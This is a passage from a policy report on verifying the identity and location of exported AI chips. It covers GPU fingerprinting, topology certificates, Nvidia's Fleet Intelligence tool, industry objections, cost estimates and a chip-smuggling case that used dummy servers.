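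Timing is the biggest obstacle to using the method for location, since a 1% variation in the 2.9-second run time corresponds to about 2,900 km over fibre. Keeping this error below 100 km would require the run time to be predictable to within one millisecond, or about 0.03%. Tee and Happel do not report how much their run times varied. Using paired runs to improve accuracy would double the length of the check.

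Registration could also be slow, because each check needs a new seed. Daily checks for five years would need about 1,800 seeds per chip. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, registration would occupy each GPU for nearly 12 hours before sale. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours.

A slow fingerprint could still be useful as a separate identity check. If a smuggler copied a chip's key, the device left behind could sign challenges but could not produce the fingerprint by itself. The smuggler would have to keep the real chip connected and interrupt its work for each request. This would make the fraud harder but would not reveal the chip's location.

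### Topology certificates

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay tested another way to identify GPUs without a key from the manufacturer. Their program measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. It condenses this map and some network measurements into a small file, a "topology certificate", that a verifier can check without a GPU. Cloud customers can run the program without special access.

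They tested the program on five rented GPUs from three generations. The map for one GPU, an RTX 5090, stayed stable during a six-hour run under full load, typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles. The program also distinguished types of chip. An H200's processing units fell into two groups of 66, and those of a newer B200 fell into two groups of 74, one on each of the two pieces of silicon in the package. An older V100 showed no such division. Checking for these differences could catch a cloud provider that charges for one model and supplies another.

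The headline figure of 100% overstates the evidence for recognizing an individual chip, because it comes from distinguishing an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of processing units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model. Tee and Happel's test is more relevant to smuggling because all 24 of their GPUs were H200s.

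The location results were encouraging where there were enough measurement probes. They placed the B200 within 44 km of its declared data center and the V100 within 270 km, and ruled out all 11 false locations in both cases. But the false locations were spread around the world, so this was easier than telling neighboring countries apart. The probes timed replies from an open network port on the host computer, which could reply without the GPU doing anything. The certificate records the two measurements together, but this does not prove that the GPU was in the same place as the computer that answered.

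Alpay and Alpay designed their method to help a customer check a cloud provider, and the customer runs the measurement program. In export enforcement, the chip's owner would run it and might be trying to deceive the verifier. The owner could submit an old map of the GPU unless the system required something new each time, as Tee and Happel's does with its seeds. Alpay and Alpay describe the certificate as a check for cooperative hosts and consider the manufacturer's attestation stronger where it is available.

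### What firmware can do and what needs new hardware

The case for a software solution is strong if the aim is only to add signed, timed replies. In its 2024 study, IAPS concluded that this was feasible in the near future and would probably require no new hardware. Petrie, who used to work on firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think it would be much work for Nvidia. The H100 demonstration is consistent with this, and so is Nvidia's own location software. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, that software uses the chips' confidential computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

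Existing chips differ in how well they suit location verification. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia planned to support it first on Blackwell chips because they have more security and attestation features, and was still studying options for older chips, which include the previous-generation H100. Some newer products place the CPU and GPU close together. IAPS considers this safer because it limits how far the CPU handling the network messages can be from the chip that signs them.

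Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect remote location checks to need newly made chips, or a second processor beside each existing chip, probably with better protection against tampering. This seems to contradict IAPS's less demanding conclusion, but the two consider different opponents. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with well-resourced governments that have a strong reason to cheat on a treaty. IAPS thinks a software system would deter most adversaries, but accepts that moderately and highly advanced ones could still manipulate it.

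The estimated timelines reflect the difference:

| Change | What it would add | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Signed replies to timed challenges | As little as six months, an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer |
| Secure processor and protective enclosure added to existing chips | Resistance to physical tampering | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
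| Redesigned chip | Stronger protection for the key inside the chip | Typically two to three years for major design changes, according to Transformer |

None of these periods includes the time needed to replace the chips already in use.

The middle option would place a secure processor beside the AI chip, for example inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart discuss this option mainly as a way to verify what a chip is computing, but it could also protect a location key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also lists tamper-proof enclosures among the proposed hardware measures and credits the idea to Happel, the co-author of the fingerprinting study. Someone would have to fit the equipment to each chip by hand, which is practical before export but much harder once the chips are spread across foreign data centers.

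Fingerprinting falls between firmware and hardware because it runs as software on unmodified GPUs, but the verifier needs a trustworthy record of each chip from before its sale. An inspector would have to make that record on site for chips already abroad, and a chip that had already reached a smuggler would probably never get one.

The choice also depends on what happens after a failed check. If the only consequence is an investigation, a firmware system can be useful even though a skilled attacker could defeat it, because inspectors can look at the hardware. AI Frontiers reports that geofencing, which automatically disables a chip in the wrong country, may need more extensive changes to the chips to be secure. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Semiconductor Engineering that a remote shutdown feature could create new vulnerabilities.

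## Nvidia's deployed tool, industry objections and costs

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of its data-center GPUs, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, compared with the 24 on which Tee and Happel tested their fingerprinting method. Nvidia introduced the software as optional monitoring and now plans to require some foreign customers to use it. This weakens the claim that a tracking mandate is infeasible, although Nvidia has published little about how the software determines a chip's location.

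### From optional software to a requirement

Nvidia demonstrated its location verification software privately before releasing it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Customers would decide whether to install it. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software's timing method would estimate a chip's location about as well as other internet services can.

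Soon afterwards Nvidia published *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* (2025), which presents the software as a way to monitor power use, temperature and faults, and does not mention smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that smugglers need not opt in. Even if Nvidia found its GPUs in China this way, it could not use the software to switch them off.

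By May 2026 the tool was generally available and free. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, as Huang prepared to testify to Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Bloomberg described this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

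The announcement, Nvidia's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their products' identity and location "for BIS audits". Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. The announcement does not extend the requirement to companies that buy GPUs for their own use, or to the resellers through whom much of the smuggling happens.

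### What Fleet Intelligence checks

The data center's operator installs a small monitoring program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays them on a dashboard. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

The best-documented check concerns the GPU's identity. Nvidia's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agent obtains measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the chip, and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware produced the measurements.

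Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations get this check. On older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, the agent reports health and inventory but performs no attestation, according to Nvidia's installation guide. Fleet Intelligence therefore currently offers no cryptographic proof of identity for a large group of chips that smugglers want. This may be a limit of the product rather than the hardware, since the earlier prototype of a timed check ran on an H100.

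How the tool determines location is less clear. The May 2026 post describes no timing check, and Nvidia's published list of what the agent monitors does not include location. The dashboard sorts GPUs into "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same site, but this grouping does not measure where the GPUs are. The main public account of the timing method is still the official's statement to Reuters. Nvidia may well do the timing on its own servers, in which case the agent's code would not reveal it.

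The missing detail matters because timing locates a GPU only if the GPU itself signs during the timed interval. If Nvidia instead times ordinary messages from the agent, the timing locates the server, which could be fetching genuine signed measurements from a GPU in another country.

The operator also fully controls the computer that runs the agent. Publishing the agent's code reassures honest customers but makes it easier for a dishonest one to write a version that reports false readings. The GPU's signature protects the attestation measurements, but not necessarily everything else the agent sends.

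Nvidia runs the servers that receive the reports. CSET would give that job to a certified third party, which would avoid having Nvidia check its own customers.

### What 100,000 GPUs leave unmeasured

The deployment is much stronger evidence of feasibility than a prototype, because it shows that operators can install the software widely and that Nvidia can process the results. But Nvidia has not disclosed how many of its GPUs are in use worldwide, so the share that the deployment figure represents is unknown. The figure may also include Hopper chips, which the tool monitors but does not attest. It is less than a quarter of the estimated 450,000 advanced chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025.

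Nvidia has published no accuracy figure for Fleet Intelligence. CSET estimates that ping-based verification in general is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Voltgrid News article relaying a Tech Times report. That accuracy would be hard to achieve because 20 miles of fibre corresponds to only about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, so both the landmark and the network route would have to be very good. Nvidia's comparison with other internet services suggests coarser accuracy, perhaps enough to identify the country.

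The tool's false alarm rate is also unknown, and it would largely determine how useful the tool was to BIS. If the tool checked 100,000 GPUs once a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would receive 100 false alerts a day.

The deployment provides the least evidence about cheating. Until November 2026 the tool was, as far as is known, voluntary for most users, and a company that volunteers to be monitored has little reason to deceive the monitor. The new requirement will add companies with more reason to deceive it. Even then, a clean record could mean that nobody cheated or that cheating went undetected. To find out which, someone would have to inspect a random sample of the sites that passed, or try to fool the system.

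### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association's description of the tracking mandates in March 2026 makes three separate complaints, and they have not aged equally well.

A legal mandate to locate AI chips would be new, but Abdou was already experimenting with timing to check computers' locations in 2013. The objection "untested" was fair in March and is still partly fair, because no public test has pitted a timed AI chip against an owner trying to cheat. This is a good reason to test methods before requiring a particular one. CSET recommends roughly this approach. Regulators would first let each responsible company choose its own form of verification, and BIS could impose the best methods after a testing period.

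"Potentially infeasible" is the weakest of the three objections, because Nvidia has deployed software that it says verifies location. The association also represents other chip companies, and Nvidia's tool doesn't prove that their products are equally ready. But the bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, which weakens the objection for them too.

AI Frontiers rejects the objection that location verification is infeasible because nobody could make it fully secure. It argues that an imperfect check can still give BIS an early sign of suspicious activity and raise a smuggler's risk of getting caught. This argument is persuasive as long as investigators do not treat a passed check as proof that a buyer is honest.

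### What Nvidia has conceded

Congressman Bill Foster, who proposed putting a trusted timing device inside the data center, says Nvidia privately accepted all along that it could implement chip tracking. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". This account comes from Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

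The account is plausible, but it comes from one person, who cosponsors the bill. Foster acknowledged that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. It is also unclear what "this" covers. The bill would accept facility inspections or company declarations as well as pings, so Nvidia could have promised to meet its requirements without promising to use pings. Foster's reference to technical safeguards suggests more than inspections, but it doesn't indicate how accurate or secure the company thought those safeguards would be.

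The CAIS Action Fund's campaign for the bill claims that "Nvidia agrees it can implement software-based location verification." Nvidia's statements from December 2025 don't support this. The company's post discusses fleet health and inventory, and mentions tracking only to deny that its GPUs contain tracking hardware. Its statement to Reuters mentions health, integrity and inventory, but not location. The official who described the timing method to Reuters came closest to conceding the point, but spoke only of "a sense of" a chip's location, which is weaker than verification.

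On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their products are, and that it will require the tool to combat smuggling. The company has therefore now publicly conceded that some form of software-based verification is possible, though not that such a system would satisfy the Chip Security Act or catch an operator who interferes with it.

Nvidia also objected that there was little smuggling to stop. Bot Mutiny reports that when the company was asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, it replied that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. This objection is about whether tracking is worthwhile and does not address whether it works.

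### Backdoors, kill switches and Chinese suspicion

Nvidia's most forceful public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, because anyone who stole the authority to send the shutdown command could disable a customer's whole data center. But a chip that signs a random number doesn't need to accept any such command, and the method can be public. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location verification without compromising its products' security. Nvidia recommends Fleet Intelligence to customers, which lends their view some support. New software still brings some risk of bugs, particularly when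 an administrator has to install it on every server.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a GPU to have a valid license before it could connect. Nvidia's warning applies much more directly to that proposal than to a check that only reports a location.

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over the H20 chip, saying that American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. The regulator's statement, as quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), names no experts and gives no technical evidence. Nvidia denied having backdoors, and Reuters linked the questioning to American politicians' calls for location verification. We can learn little from the accusation about what the chips can do, but it strongly suggests that merely discussing tracking can make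 a foreign government wary of them.

The optional design helped Nvidia answer such suspicions in December 2025, when it could say that its GPUs had no tracking hardware and that customers chose whether to install the software. The GPUs still have no tracking hardware, but a neocloud in Malaysia or France no longer has a choice about the software. Nvidia has not publicly explained how it would reassure a foreign government that objects to the requirement.

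Lost sales are a separate worry. After President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, foreign policy experts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it. In permitted countries, the concern is more about delay. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, calling the new American measures "another hurdle". He objected mostly to the extra compliance requirements that vetted customers face under new US export rules, and said the company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. For honest buyers, a location check may be an easy way to avoid longer delays.

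### What a timing system would cost

Two cost estimates from IAPS researchers seem to disagree. The institute's 2024 study estimated that a software solution would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same study, give under $1 million for developing the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers.

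The simplest way to reconcile the figures is to treat the first, less than $1 million, as the cost of the software alone. Transformer also describes it as the cost of the firmware update. The landmarks would then account for nearly all the expense, at $12.5 million to $62.5 million over five years, so quoting $1 million as the price of the whole system understates it many times over.

The total is still small for each chip. If the network served a million chips, it would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year. It could also be cheaper if it had fewer servers. Spread over 500 landmarks, the annual estimate comes to $5,000 to $25,000 per server, and at those rates the several dozen landmarks that IAPS thought sufficient for ruling out restricted countries would cost perhaps $1 million a year or less at the low end. (The number of servers behind the estimate is an assumption here.)

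These figures leave out the chip registry, the staff who would follow up alerts and the time that data centers would spend on compliance. Follow-up could easily become the largest expense if false alarms were common. CSET judges overall that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

### Pings against inspections

Feldgoise and colleagues compared timing pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

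The main reason is that a landmark can serve many more chips at little extra cost, while each new data center requires another inspection. If an inspection cost $25,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the highest landmark estimate of $12.5 million would cover 500 inspections a year. Inspections would be better value only if those 500 visits found more diverted chips than a year of repeated checks on every registered chip.

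The ten million simulated scenarios are based on assumptions rather than observations of smuggling. The key assumption is how often smugglers can beat the timing check. If they always could, pings would detect nothing, and any inspection that found a diverted chip would outperform them. Inspections never did, so the simulation can't have included a scenario in which every diverted chip escaped the pings but inspectors still found some. The result is therefore good evidence that pings are cheaper than inspections if they work reasonably well, but it isn't evidence that they work that well.

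### The dummy servers

Inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The three included an executive and a senior employee. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of real servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

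An inspector who only counted boxes and read the stickers could have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the equipment runs. For stronger confirmation, the inspector can have a powered-on chip attest its identity. A replica with no working GPU would fail this check immediately, but the check takes longer than reading a serial number.

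Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a cheaper test, in which BIS picks a chip by its serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a smuggled chip back in time. CSET thinks mail-in inspections are not secure enough, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could move the right serial number onto a different chip or send a replica. Attestation would also help here, provided nobody has copied the chip's key.

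The dummy servers also could not have answered a timing system's challenge. If a registry had listed the missing GPUs and required regular replies, the missing replies would have given inspectors a reason to visit and switch the servers on. A smuggler with copied keys could keep sending replies, but would still need hardware on the site that could fool an inspector who checked more than the labels.
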